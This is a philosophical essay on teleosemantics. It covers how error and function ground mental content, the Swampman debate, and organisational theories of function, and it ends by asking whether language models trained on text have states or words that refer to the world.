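Teleosemiotics faces this difficulty too. When a frog strikes at a fly, Hutto and Myin can say that the fly and the speck are the same object, so they need not choose between them. But a frog may also strike at a pellet, which is a speck and not a fly. If that strike fails by the frog's own biological standard, something has to make food the target rather than specks.

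### When a new description explains more

Redescribing something isn't a fault if the new description reveals a pattern that the old one misses. The desert ant that runs home by path integration is a good example. Let the nest be at position 0 and suppose that the ant has wandered to position p, where p gives both distance and direction. If its estimate is accurate, it is ready to run −p. An experimenter now picks the ant up and moves it by d, to p + d. The ant makes the run it was going to make anyway, and ends up at

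(p + d) − p = d.

The ant therefore ends up displaced from the nest by the same distance and in the same direction as the experimenter moved it. An ant carried 20 metres east will start searching about 20 metres east of the nest, whether it had wandered 30 metres north or 50 metres south-west. Its muscle movements would be different each time, and a record of them wouldn't show what the runs had in common. If we treat the ant's inner state as an estimate of where the nest is, we can see the pattern and also tell what would have happened otherwise. If the experimenter had carried the ant west, it would have searched to the west, and if nobody had moved it, it would have got home.

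In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to reviewers of his book of the same name, Shea says it is central to his theory that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why something goes wrong. A system succeeds, in his sense, when it achieves the outcome it has the function of achieving, whether or not that outcome is good. Accurate representations can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart. One reviewer, Robert Rupert, objected that cognitive scientists explain many things besides success and failure. Shea suspects that Rupert is right about much of their work, but thinks explanations of success and failure still show what makes something a representation, and that cognitive scientists can then use representations to explain other things.

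A critic could reply that the correspondence between the ant's state and the nest's position is enough to predict where the ant's run will end. This seems correct, since someone who knew how the state changed as the ant walked could make that prediction without knowing anything about evolution. The selected function instead explains why ants keep this estimate at all and why stopping 20 metres from the nest counts as a failure. But a critic who accepts both the correspondence and the function has accepted most of what Millikan means by content, even if the critic doesn't call it that.

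Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a more cautious claim for the programme. In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998), he says these theories have an advantage over other naturalistic theories in explaining how error and unreliable representation are possible. In later work, he, Shea and Cao treat the contents of simple signals as only possible "precursors" of meaning in the full sense. The ant example supports this modest assessment, because we can easily explain the ant's error in terms of content without supposing that it has beliefs like ours.

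In other cases, talk of content explains hardly anything. A frog whose brain has been destroyed but whose spinal cord still works can wipe irritants off various parts of its body, using more than one limb. The wiping presumably has a function. Suppose that each patch of skin has its own direct connection to the muscles that wipe it. We could say that activity in one of these connections correctly represents an irritant on that patch. But the wipe removes the same irritant that triggers it, so saying this doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the connection itself.

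Shea would agree that a frog with only such direct connections wouldn't be using representations to wipe its skin. But he thinks that some other simple systems do have representations, even where content explains little or nothing about their behaviour, because representations "are not posited, they are discovered". He compares this to natural selection among moths, which still takes place even if we can explain why a forest with dark tree trunks has more dark moths just by saying that predators ate the others. The comparison is of limited help, because biologists largely agree on what counts as natural selection, while philosophers don't agree on what counts as representation. Someone like Burge can therefore accept every fact about a simple system and still deny that Shea has discovered a representation in it.

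## Past selection or present organisation as the source of norms

The best-known test of whether content needs a history is Davidson's Swampman, a copy of Davidson that lightning accidentally makes out of a dead tree. Swampman leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

Swampman is as well coupled to his surroundings as anyone. A car coming towards him controls what his eyes register, stepping aside changes what they register next, and he'll die if he doesn't move. If experience depends only on the present state of a body, he also feels afraid. But he has no history, so on Millikan's definition none of his parts has a function. Millikan remarks that thinking is no more his brain's function than making good soup for a cannibal would be. Without functions, his states aren't supposed to match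 any condition, so nothing he seems to believe is true or false.

Davidson denies his double any thoughts because it has never met anyone or anything. Millikan, who published a similar example three years earlier, says such a double would have no beliefs or hopes because its evolutionary history would be wrong. A newborn baby has also met almost nobody, but it has the right evolutionary history.

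The table below separates coupling from selection history. "Coupled" here means having both real-time control and feedback.

| | History of selection | No history of selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Coupled now** | A frog | Swampman |
| **Not coupled now** | A language model trained only on text (disputed) | A rock |

Philosophers disagree about whether training gives a language model the right kind of functions, and about whether text can connect it to the things the text is about.

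On the standard view, coupling isn't enough for content, though the Swampman example leaves open whether it is necessary. This counts against the redescription charge. If teleosemantics only restated a present coupling in terms of correctness and error, it would treat Davidson and Swampman alike, which it doesn't. Cojocariu counts evolutionary history as part of an organism's coupling, so he could reply that Swampman isn't coupled to his surroundings either. But that reply would rest on much the same reason Millikan gives for denying that Swampman has beliefs.

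### Whether the theory can afford to exclude Swampman

Many philosophers can't accept that Swampman has no beliefs. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a conference paper, mentions an informal survey in which naturalistically minded colleagues gave this as their main reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) reports that Neander and others answer the Swampman objection by saying that Swampman is fictional and a theory of content only has to be right about real creatures. Peters objects that the first animal with any new kind of detector was a real creature in Swampman's position. Papineau had already granted that actual cases would threaten the theory if there were enough of them. To justify requiring a history of selection, a defender therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on Swampman being imaginary.

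Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, argues that a history of selection belongs to the nature of representation as H2O belongs to the nature of water. People could recognise water before they knew any chemistry, but a different liquid that looked and tasted the same still wouldn't be water. Similarly, on this view, Swampman would only be a fake representer. Papineau concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, since a frog's strike succeeds when there is an insect in the right place, wherever the frog's wiring came from.

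Peter Schulte doubts that a history of selection makes a state a representation in the way that chemical structure makes a liquid water. Chemical structure does so because it explains how water behaves. Water also covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain how representing states behave now, since Swampman's states behave the same way without one.

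Papineau replies that the essence of a kind has to explain why its members share so many features, but needn't explain each member's behaviour. Sophisticated eyes evolved independently dozens of times, yet the representational systems of different animals have a lot in common. For example, they typically recognise the same thing under varied conditions and adjust through learning. Papineau thinks these features keep occurring together because selection shaped all the systems to fit behaviour to circumstances. He compares the systems to animals that catch insects in flight, such as swallows, bats and dragonflies, which have acute senses and large mouths or beaks because selection shaped them for the same task.

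This comparison helps Papineau less than it seems to. Suppose a swallow formed by accident and spent the summer catching flies in flight. Papineau says that nothing can belong to this group without the right history of selection, but most people would surely say that the bird belonged to it despite its very strange origin. Selection may explain why the group exists without being what makes each animal a member.

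Millikan worries that the dispute could be about words. To show that it isn't, she argues that Swampman falls outside human psychology. What we learn from a few people usually applies to others because humans copy their genes from a common stock and selection removes many harmful changes. Nothing like this connects Swampman with people in general, so we can predict what he'll do only from what we know of Davidson, whose structure he happens to share. Richmond says in *What really lives in the swamp* that many philosophers regard this kind of reply as conclusive. It does seem to show that Swampman isn't human, but Millikan thinks that frogs, which aren't human either, have representations.

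Millikan's better argument is that present connections can't determine what a thought is about. Swampman has a brain state like the one Davidson had when he thought of his wife. Her setting it off isn't enough to make it about her, because her sister may set it off too if Swampman mistakes one for the other. Some of his other states, such as the one that matches Davidson's thought of the metal molybdenum, may never be connected to their supposed objects. So we have to ask what would set off each state in other possible situations. In some of these, Davidson's wife wears a perfect disguise, or Swampman spends his life in a laboratory full of illusions. Millikan argues that we can't tell from Swampman's present condition which of these situations to dismiss as abnormal. In Davidson's case, we can look at how he learned to recognise his wife.

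Millikan admits that she puts the burden of proof on her opponents. Her argument also works better for thoughts about particular people than for simpler contents. Papineau finds it odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* looks for a compromise. Something in Swampman's brain matches the layout of Davidson's house well enough to guide him around it, so for practical purposes we can call it a model of the house. A hiker could use a rock in the same way if it happened to have the right shape. But neither the rock nor the structure in Swampman's brain is supposed to match anything. If someone moved Davidson to a planet similar to Earth, we could work out which of his perceptual judgements were now false. We couldn't do this for Swampman, because his model was never supposed to fit a particular world.

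Swampman might soon acquire content. If he burns his tongue on hot coffee and learns to wait, the learning could give some of his states functions, as it did for Dretske's rat. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes an even weaker requirement, that content must depend on structures that persist because of the kind of cause that gives them a function. If helping to keep Swampman alive is such a cause, his brain may meet this requirement soon after it forms.

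### Functions without a history

Other philosophers keep the link between content and function but define functions without mentioning the past. Michael Tye suggested that if a creature has no design, its normal conditions are those of the place where it has settled, provided that it functions well there. Peters objects by imagining an animal that avoids a harmless slithery creature. Avoiding it only wastes energy, so on Tye's account the animal's signal isn't about that creature. But if the slithery creatures catch a disease that would kill the animal, the signal comes to be about them, although nothing in the animal has changed. Peters directs this objection at Tye's theory of consciousness, on which the change could give the animal a conscious experience. The objection is less damaging to a theory of content, because teleosemanticists already accept that content depends on things outside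 the animal.

*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) examines two more developed theories, by Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay. For Schroeder, functions come from regulation. A regulating system registers whether it has reached a goal state and uses this feedback to adjust itself towards the goal, as a body does with its temperature. On this view, a toad's neural signal represents prey if the system that produces the signal regulates it to match the presence of prey.

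Nanay defines a trait's function by what would contribute to its owner's fitness, and applies this definition only to representations that directly guide action. Someone reaching for a cup needs to represent its position, size and weight. Their brain state represents the weight if carrying information about the weight would contribute to their fitness.

Hundertmark's argument against both theories runs as follows:

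1. On these theories, a state has content only if the mechanism that produces or uses it has a certain disposition. For Schroeder, the producer must be disposed to change the state when it doesn't match the world. For Nanay, the user must be disposed to increase fitness when the state carries the right information.
2. Whether the mechanism would actually do this depends on the rest of the body and on the surroundings.
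3. We can judge the disposition either in the organism's actual body and surroundings or under standard conditions.
4. If we use the actual ones, an injury or a bad environment can deprive a state of its content.
5. If we use standard conditions, we have to say what makes them standard. The most plausible answer is that they are conditions in which everything works as designed, and design in organisms comes from selection.
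6. Content is therefore either too easy to lose or historical after all.

Suppose someone hallucinates a face in a completely dark room. The visual system can't correct the hallucination, because no light reaches the eyes. If the actual conditions count, on Schroeder's theory the hallucination has no content, so it isn't a hallucination of a face. On Nanay's theory, a badly injured animal that can no longer do anything for its fitness has no representations to guide its actions. Since he uses these representations to distinguish actions from mere movements, the animal can't act, even if it is limping towards water.

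Appealing to standard conditions avoids these results. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include cling film. Similarly, we can say that a blindfolded person's visual system keeps its disposition, because the standard conditions for that disposition are a connection to healthy eyes and working muscles in a well-lit place. But Hundertmark thinks we regard those conditions as standard because the system was designed for them.

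The fifth step is the weakest. We don't need to know where sugar came from to regard cling film as an interference, so standard conditions don't always depend on history. Hundertmark allows for a non-historical account but says that its defenders still have to supply one. They could propose that the standard conditions for a visual system are those in which the whole animal maintains itself, which would bring them close to organisational accounts of function.

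### Norms from keeping going

*The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama 2024) gives a reason to look for norms in the individual organism. Natural selection acts on populations, so on the standard theory a function belongs to a type of trait, such as the frog's visual system in general. But individual frogs make mistakes, and each frog's own visual system is a token of that type. Rama thinks a theory of content must explain purposes by past events, because a future meal can't cause a present strike. Rama thinks the theory must also identify the present, intrinsic properties that make a particular system capable of representing, and so distinguish a person from a rock.

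Rama argues that selection explains how a population evolved but not how an individual in it works, and that using the population's evolution to explain the individual commits what critics in developmental biology call the phylogeny fallacy. Rama adds that the problem extends beyond Swampman, because teleosemantics also doesn't identify the properties inside an ordinary human that make the human a representer.

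Rama is right that selection doesn't tell us how a particular frog's neurons work. But the demand for an intrinsic difference begs the question against the standard theory. A woman is a grandmother because of her relation to other people, and teleosemanticists think being a representation is also relational. They can also judge a token by the standard for its type, as they do when they count one frog's strike at a pellet as a mistake. Rama admits it is hard to meet both requirements at once and suggests looking at how mechanisms changed step by step along a lineage.

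A more radical alternative takes norms from the organism's present organisation. Barandiaran and Rama defend a view of this kind in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. A living thing needs a constant supply of energy to hold together, and its parts produce and maintain one another. On organisational accounts, a part's function is its contribution to keeping such a system going. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on it. The body's needs also determine how fast the heart should pump, so a heart that is too slow for them is failing, whatever earlier hearts did.

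Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea from organs to behaviour. They start with sensorimotor schemes, such as reaching for a visible object. These are reliable patterns of sensing and moving that depend on the brain, the body and the surroundings. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think that a large network of habits that support one another can give an individual an identity and norms of its own. An action goes wrong when it disrupts the coordination between these schemes and the individual's goals.

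Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a well-known mistake that infants make. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant may keep reaching there even after watching someone hide it somewhere else. They attribute the mistake to a lack of coordination among the infant's own goals and schemes, without asking what natural selection favoured.

Organisational accounts start with an organism that keeps itself going by exchanging energy and materials with its surroundings. Cojocariu says teleosemantics takes such an organism for granted, but organisational accounts openly require it and don't claim to find norms in anything else. In Wu's terms, this is a scope limitation. But on these accounts, Swampman's heart has a function as soon as his body depends on it, and the first animal with a prey detector can make a mistake by snapping at a seed. The norms also depend on what the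 individual needs now, so failing to meet them can harm it.

The restriction makes it harder, however, to explain the beaver's tail slap, which benefits other beavers. An organisational account must either treat the colony as the self-maintaining system or deny that warning is the slap's function. Habits raise a different problem, because the norms of a network of routines can conflict with those of the body. A smoker's morning cigarette, for example, may support the network while damaging the smoker's lungs. Barandiaran and Rama hold that the network depends on the body and contributes to it, but this doesn't settle which norm should count when the two conflict.

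Having a function doesn't automatically give something content, since hearts have functions but don't represent anything. Barandiaran and Rama say they are mainly concerned with the "teleo" part of teleosemantics. A frog's need for food might explain why striking at a pellet is a failure, but we would still have to decide whether the frog's signal means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing".

These accounts may also assume an organism's norms rather than explain them. Barandiaran and Rama write that each part relies on the "proper functioning" of the others. If "proper" already implies a norm, the definition is circular. We can avoid this by saying only that each part depends on what the others do. But the fact that the liver dies if the heart stops doesn't obviously make the heart's stopping a failure. A whirlpool also persists only while energy flows through it, and nobody thinks its dying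 away is a failure. Barandiaran and Rama point out that organisms, unlike whirlpools, produce their own parts, but we still need to know why this difference would introduce a norm.

Selection theorists have a similar problem, because we can ask why an organ ought to do what earlier organs did. Papineau accepts that selection doesn't provide an "ought" in this strong sense. He notes that our knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that we should hit anyone. Each theory instead gives a standard by which something can succeed or fail. In organisational accounts the standard comes from what keeps the organism going, and in selection theories it comes from what helped to preserve earlier items of the same kind. Neither standard is circular as long as we can describe it without using the word "proper".

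Past selection and present organisation can give different standards for the same animal. Suppose that a frog goes blind and a keeper feeds it by hand for years. Selection theorists can still say that its eyes are defective, because its ancestors' eyes helped them catch food. But this frog survives without sight, so its present organisation doesn't seem to require working eyes. An organisational theorist could say that frogs in general need to see, but that would bring back the types that Rama wanted to avoid, and history too if ancestry makes something a frog.

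## Language models and causal links that run through text

Unlike frogs, ants and bees, a language model has contact only with text. To train one, engineers give it part of a document, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjust its internal settings to make the actual next piece more probable. The model turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and transforms these vectors many times before predicting. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of the vectors are about things outside language. They circulated a first draft in April 2023 and published the paper in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. Cojocariu replied to the 2025 preprint, but the published version relies on the same two conditions.

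Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the doubt about language models with a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would give itself away if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop that part of the story because language models often answer such questions plausibly, though a plausible answer could still fail to be about coconuts.

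Their argument that some models' states are about the world goes roughly as follows:

1. The problem concerns referential grounding. Links from a word to sensory images, to other words, to a conversational partner's assumptions or to a database only connect representations with more representations.
2. A state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something in the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.
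3. A model trained only on text can have states that meet both conditions.
4. When such states help to produce a model's outputs, the outputs are about the world too, whether or not anyone interprets them.

They don't claim that these models have minds, are conscious, understand language, know what their words mean or have any idea of truth. A state could meet both conditions in a system that had none of these, much as the frog's signal can be false without the frog having the concept of falsehood.

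Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the selection condition is harder to meet than the causal condition. They think the causal condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its causes. Cojocariu accepts that causal links run from the world through text to the model, but denies that they are the kind teleosemantics relies on.

### What gets through the text

People who write about fires have usually seen some, and what they write reflects how fires behave. Even the form of language reflects the world to some extent, since people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "veni, vidi, vici". *Understanding AI* (2024) calls the resulting connection "indirect causal grounding" and compares the whole body of human writing to a huge mirror of the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model detects only "second-order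 regularities", or patterns in how people describe the patterns they find. Cojocariu likewise says a model's states track regularities in text, not in the world that produced it.

A simple calculation shows what an intermediary does to information. Suppose that a statement is as likely to be true as false, that a writer reports it correctly nine times in ten, and that a state in the model agrees with the writer nine times in ten. The state matches the facts when both links work or both fail, which happens with probability

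(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82.

The extra link weakens the connection without breaking it. It can even help if there are several writers. If three of them report independently and the model's state always follows the majority, it matches the facts with probability

0.9³ + (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) = 0.972,

which is better than any of the writers managed alone. Real writers copy one another, so the gain would be smaller in practice, but a link through text isn't necessarily weaker than a single direct look.

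The causal condition alone can't settle which part of a causal chain a state represents, and teleosemanticists look to functions to decide this. The critic can point out that a language model responds only to text, in the sense that once we know the training text, finding out the facts tells us nothing more about the state that training produced. In the same sense, the frog responds only to light. Once we know what pattern of light reached its eye, finding out whether a fly or a pellet was there tells us nothing more about whether its fibres fired. If this showed that a model's states could be only about text, it would also show that the frog's signal could be only about light.

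### Photographs and maps

The timing still differs, because a fly affects the frog's fibres while it is there, whereas the fires that people wrote about affected the model only through its training. Cojocariu therefore counts the fires as part of the model's causal ancestry, not as something it is coupled to, and he compares the model with a photograph of a cat. Light from a real cat struck the camera's sensor, and the photograph preserves the cat's shape and colours because the camera was built to preserve such things. Yet he thinks no one would say the photograph refers to the cat. He then imagines an AI-generated picture that looks the same but has no real cat as its source. He says a language model is in the position of the generated picture. Its states have the right structure, but he denies that such correspondence amounts to contact.

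People might not deny that a photograph represents its subject. A border officer who finds someone else's face in a passport, for example, treats the photograph as the wrong one. Cojocariu could reply that it counts as wrong only because officers use it to identify people. But then the photograph example doesn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, because they require that a system use the information its states carry, and a photograph on its own doesn't use anything.

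Many of the people whose writing trained the model have lived in Paris or visited it, so the model's states about Paris trace back through text to a particular city. The generated picture isn't of any particular cat, so it is a poor comparison for much of what a model produces. The picture is more like a story about a made-up person.

Cojocariu also compares a model to a map that someone has drawn from other maps without visiting the terrain. But that map still represents the terrain. If its maker copied a bridge that fell down last year, the map is wrong about the bridge. The example therefore suggests that a representation can still be about something when it is derived from other representations, even if nobody checks it against the thing it represents.

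Cojocariu is right that sharing a structure with something isn't enough to represent it. Williams (2025) agrees in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, arguing that a correspondence between a model's states and the world could give those states content about the world only if the model exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. Suppose a model's vectors for French cities are arranged roughly as the cities are on a map. The arrangement might be a by-product that doesn't affect what the model writes. But if the model uses it to work out which of two cities is further north, and gets the answer wrong when an experimenter disturbs the arrangement, then the correspondence helps explain the model's success at that task.

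Williams sees a remaining difficulty in that models take in and produce only text, which seems to prevent them from doing the right sorts of tasks. In the example, we could describe the model's task as naming the city that is further north, or just as producing the name that people would have written. The correspondence with geography helps with both, but if only the second is the model's task, the arrangement might represent patterns in text that happen to follow the geography. We can't choose between these descriptions by looking more closely at the correspondence.

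### Uranium, quarks and the colour of apples

People also know many things only through intermediaries. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, but they can still talk and think about it. In their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* for the Brains Blog, a philosophy website, they add quarks and ancient cities, which we know through instruments, diagrams, books and other people's testimony. They regard a language model as one more link in such a chain of intermediaries. The model depends on people for its connection to uranium, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think this dependence explains how the model's states came to be about uranium and doesn't show that those states aren't about it.

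They concede that the comparison with people has a limit, because people depend on testimony for some of what they know, while a model trained on text depends on it for everything. They call this a substantial difference from the biological case.

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a response to the first draft, Harnad treats that difference as decisive. He agrees that most words can be grounded through other words, and cites a study of dictionaries which found that someone who knew roughly a thousand words could learn the rest from definitions. But those thousand words must be grounded in some other way, because grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". In his view, blind people can learn about the visual world from sighted people because they connect what they hear with their own direct experience of other things, whereas a language model has no experience to connect with what it is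 told.

Harnad's argument could mean that the causal chain behind a word must at some point lead outside language. A language model's words meet this requirement, because their chain leads back to writers who handled apples and saw fires. But even the Chinese dictionary in Harnad's original example meets it. Its writers had encountered horses, so its entries have causal links to horses. If grounding required only such links, the dictionary would never have posed a puzzle.

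He seems instead to mean that the chain must lead out of language within the same learner. The learner must be able to recognise and handle some of the things its words refer to, or the words won't mean anything *to* the learner. This is a reasonable requirement if the question is whether a model understands what it writes. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it does, and Harnad says he doesn't really know what they mean by "intrinsic meaning". To some extent, then, the two sides are answering different questions.

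Coelho Mollo and Millière object to Harnad that linking a word to sensory representations doesn't help unless something connects those representations to the world. This objection works against a theory that stops at sensory representations, but it has less force against the requirement in Harnad's reply, because being able to pick up an apple isn't just another representation of one.

The comparison with testimony shows that a person can represent a thing without having encountered it, but not that a system could represent anything if it had never encountered anything. Everyone who has learned about quarks from a book has also encountered tables, dogs and other people. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether reference requires this human kind of involvement with the world, or whether human reference is only one form of it. We can't settle that question by noting that all the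 familiar examples are human.

### A model of Earth taken to Mars

Cojocariu's other main example concerns settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 of Earth's and going outside without protection is fatal. The settlers' language begins to change. "Heavy" and "light" apply to a different range of objects, "outside" stops implying open air, and weather words describe dust storms instead of rain. Nobody plans these changes, which happen because the settlers live with the new conditions. But the model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu says it is a map of Earth "connected to nothing underfoot" until its makers train it on what the settlers have written.

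The suggestion is dangerous because it falsely implies that there is breathable air outside, and only something with content can be false. A man who left his home town thirty years ago might think that there is still a bakery by the station. The bakery closed long ago, but his belief didn't change. We would say that his belief is out of date, but still about the town. The displaced desert ant is in much the same position as the model, and its estimate of where the nest is has become wrong.

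One could instead say that the model's states represent conditions on Earth, where people often go outside for fresh air. On that reading the states are still true and the mistake is relying on them on Mars, but they have content either way.

Cojocariu has a good reply, though. The falsehood might belong only to the English sentences the model produces. Last year's tide table is wrong about today's tides, but nobody thinks the marks on the page represent the sea independently of how people use them. Likewise, the settlers may read a false sentence even if no vector in the model is false. So the Mars example can't show that the model's internal states have content. It doesn't show that they lack content either, because an out-of-date representation would fail in the same way.

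The example does show a difference in how errors get corrected. The settlers' beliefs about the outside will soon change because the place itself affects them. Mars can't affect the trained model's states until somebody writes about the planet. This is a serious practical weakness, but the man with the false belief about the bakery has a similar one while he stays away and hears no news.

People on Earth have already written a great deal about Mars. Cojocariu has presumably never been there, and his figure for its gravity comes from instruments and calculations. A model trained on Earth could have learned the same figure from the same sources, though it might not apply that figure when a settler asked how to relax.

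### When the model reads a gauge

A language model responds to the text its users give it, even if, as Cojocariu supposes, its associations won't change without new training. If a settler writes that the base is on Mars and that nobody can breathe outside, the states the model forms while answering depend partly on that message. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many current systems also look up documents, use external memory and operate other software. Such a system could read this morning's reports without being retrained.

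Suppose someone connects the model to a pressure gauge outside the base, which adds a reading to the model's input every minute. When the pressure falls, the reading changes, and so do some of the model's states. These states can pass a test like the one Cojocariu set for the frog, whose fibres stop firing when the fly goes. They are under real-time control, although a gauge and a line of text come between them and the air.

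This coupling covers only the states the model forms in response to a reading, not everything else it learned on Earth, so the model could read the pressure correctly and still give bad advice. A reading alone doesn't give a state content, any more than rising steam gives content to a saucepan lid. The state must also have the function of carrying information about the pressure, and that function would have to come from how the system's makers built or trained it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it isn't clear whether the content in such systems would belong to the original model, a temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of steps that uses the tool over time.

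Cojocariu wouldn't accept the gauge as a solution. He says that adding a camera to a model supplies sensory data but not the kind of learning that turns data into experience, which for him happens through one encounter after another in a creature that cares about what it meets. This objection differs from the one about Mars. If a model with live readings still lacks grounding, then its states' failure to covary with current conditions can't have been the main reason for denying it grounding. Cojocariu is now requiring felt experience and stakes, a requirement that teleosemanticists have independent reasons to reject.

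A model might have a more direct causal link to objects' shapes through images than through descriptions, because an image preserves an object's shape and the word for the object doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that photographs usually reach a model through human choices, since somebody decided where to point the camera. But the link through images might be more direct even if the model never controlled the camera.

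### The bee that hasn't seen the nectar

Cojocariu includes bees in his list of organisms that acquire content through "direct environmental coupling". This fits the forager that finds nectar and returns to dance, but it fits the bees that follow the dance much less well. They haven't been to the meadow, and the nectar has affected them only through the forager's movements. If someone cut down the flowers just after the forager left, its dance would be the same and the followers would set off in the same direction.

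One of the standard examples of teleosemantics, the honeybee dance, therefore includes a mediated link. On Millikan's theory, the dance can be right or wrong about nectar that the bee following it has never encountered. So a critic can't object to a language model merely because its information came through somebody else's signals.

The critic can still point to direct contact at both ends of the bees' chain. A bee visited the nectar shortly before the dance, and the followers will soon fly out and either find it or not. Each dance also has its own recent cause, so dances change when the flowers do, and past bees ate what dances led them to. The writing behind a language model's output may be years old, and only the model's readers, not the model itself, go and find out whether what it says is true.

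One can also treat the whole hive as the system in contact with the meadow, but then one could make a similar claim about language models. People write about things they have encountered, a model turns the writing into an answer, and other people act on the answer. If signals between bees can make a hive one coupled system, one would need a reason to deny that writers, models and readers can form one too. The best reason may be that a bee that follows a dance can later forage for itself and return with its own dance, which a model trained only on text can't do.

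The comparison also raises a question about where the content is. Suppose a mechanical bee recorded the dances of returning foragers and repeated them for bees that had missed them. A repeated dance would send the bees to the right place or the wrong one, just as the original would, so it seems fair to call it right or wrong about the nectar. But it wouldn't follow that anything inside the machine represented nectar, because the repeated dance might owe its content entirely to the practice it copied.

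### Meaning in the model's words

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) applies this idea to language models. He doubts that a model's internal states meet the conditions that theories like Millikan's set for thoughts, at least if the model has only learned to predict text. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer that its words are meaningless, because the meaning of words depends on a language that already exists, and someone can use them meaningfully without having connected any of them to the world themselves.

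One of the theories Grindrod uses is the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. For Evans, a name belongs to a practice in which people share information about whatever it names. Producers deal with the thing itself and can add to that information, while consumers use the name by drawing on what producers have supplied. (Millikan uses the same two words for mechanisms, not people.) Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can all use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod thinks that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. On this view, the sceptic is partly right, because a model depends entirely on speakers who have dealt with the world directly.

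Since Saul Kripke's work on names, many philosophers have thought that "Nixon" refers to Nixon because a chain of uses leads back to the occasion when he received the name (Ostertag 2025). But if somebody names a dog after Fidel Castro, the chain for the dog's name leads back to the politician too, so Kripke required each speaker to intend to refer to the same thing as earlier speakers. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod considers a version of Evans's theory without this intention, which needs another way to determine which Castro the name refers to when a language model uses it. He mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens later in a conversation can settle what a word referred to.

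Millikan's theory of language doesn't require a mental state behind each use of a word. Grindrod suggests that a new use is meaningful if the word's function is part of the reason somebody, or something, reproduced it. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand doesn't meet this condition, because the words' functions had no effect on its path. Grindrod thinks a language model does meet it, because training has made the model sensitive to the factors that led people to choose particular words, including the words' functions.

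Grindrod denies this of a much simpler program, which looks only at the previous word and picks the one that most often follows it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) disagrees, arguing that even programs of this general kind produce meaningful text. Millikan's theory seems to imply that they do. If the program prints "burned" after "Rome", that is because people have written "burned" there, and they wrote it because the word served its function. The function is therefore part of the explanation, although the program is far less sensitive to it than a language model is. Grindrod would need to say how sensitive a system has to be to produce meaningful text.

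If simple programs can produce meaningful words, then we can learn little about what goes on inside a system from the fact that its words are meaningful. Grindrod and Cojocariu may therefore both be partly right. A model's sentence could be about Birmingham because of how English speakers have used the name, even if none of the model's vectors is about the city. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* similarly treats the inherited history of words only as an explanation of how a model's words may be connected to earlier human uses.

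Grindrod separates the inherited history of words from skill at prediction with the example of a complex artificial language whose expressions have never referred to anything. A model trained on enough of this language could presumably become very good at continuing its texts, but neither the model's words nor its vectors could inherit reference from the people who wrote them. Engineers might train a model on English by exactly the same method, and its vectors could be about something because English words have been used to refer to things in the world. Whether the vectors have the function of representing those things depends on what the training selected them to do.

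## What the training of language models selects for

A language model starts with more or less random weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the model affects the next. Engineers train the model by gradient descent. After a prediction, a program calculates how a tiny adjustment to each weight would have changed the error, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that would have reduced it.

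A very simple case shows how this favours some internal states over others. Suppose that a state is either active or inactive, and that a connection of strength w links it to the word "burned". When the state is active, the model gives "burned" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

At the start w is 0, so p is 1/2 and the state makes no difference to the prediction. If "burned" does come next, gradient descent raises w in proportion to 1 − p. If it doesn't, gradient descent lowers w in proportion to p. So if "burned" follows in a fraction q of the cases where the state is active, the average change in w is proportional to

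q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

If "burned" follows the state nine times in ten, the state gains influence until p is about 0.9, but if "burned" follows only half the time, the state gains no lasting influence. The program carries the same calculation back through the model's layers, so training also changes what activates each state.

This closely resembles the case of Dretske's rat, whose training gave a brain state control over lever presses because that state indicated that a light was on.

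### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

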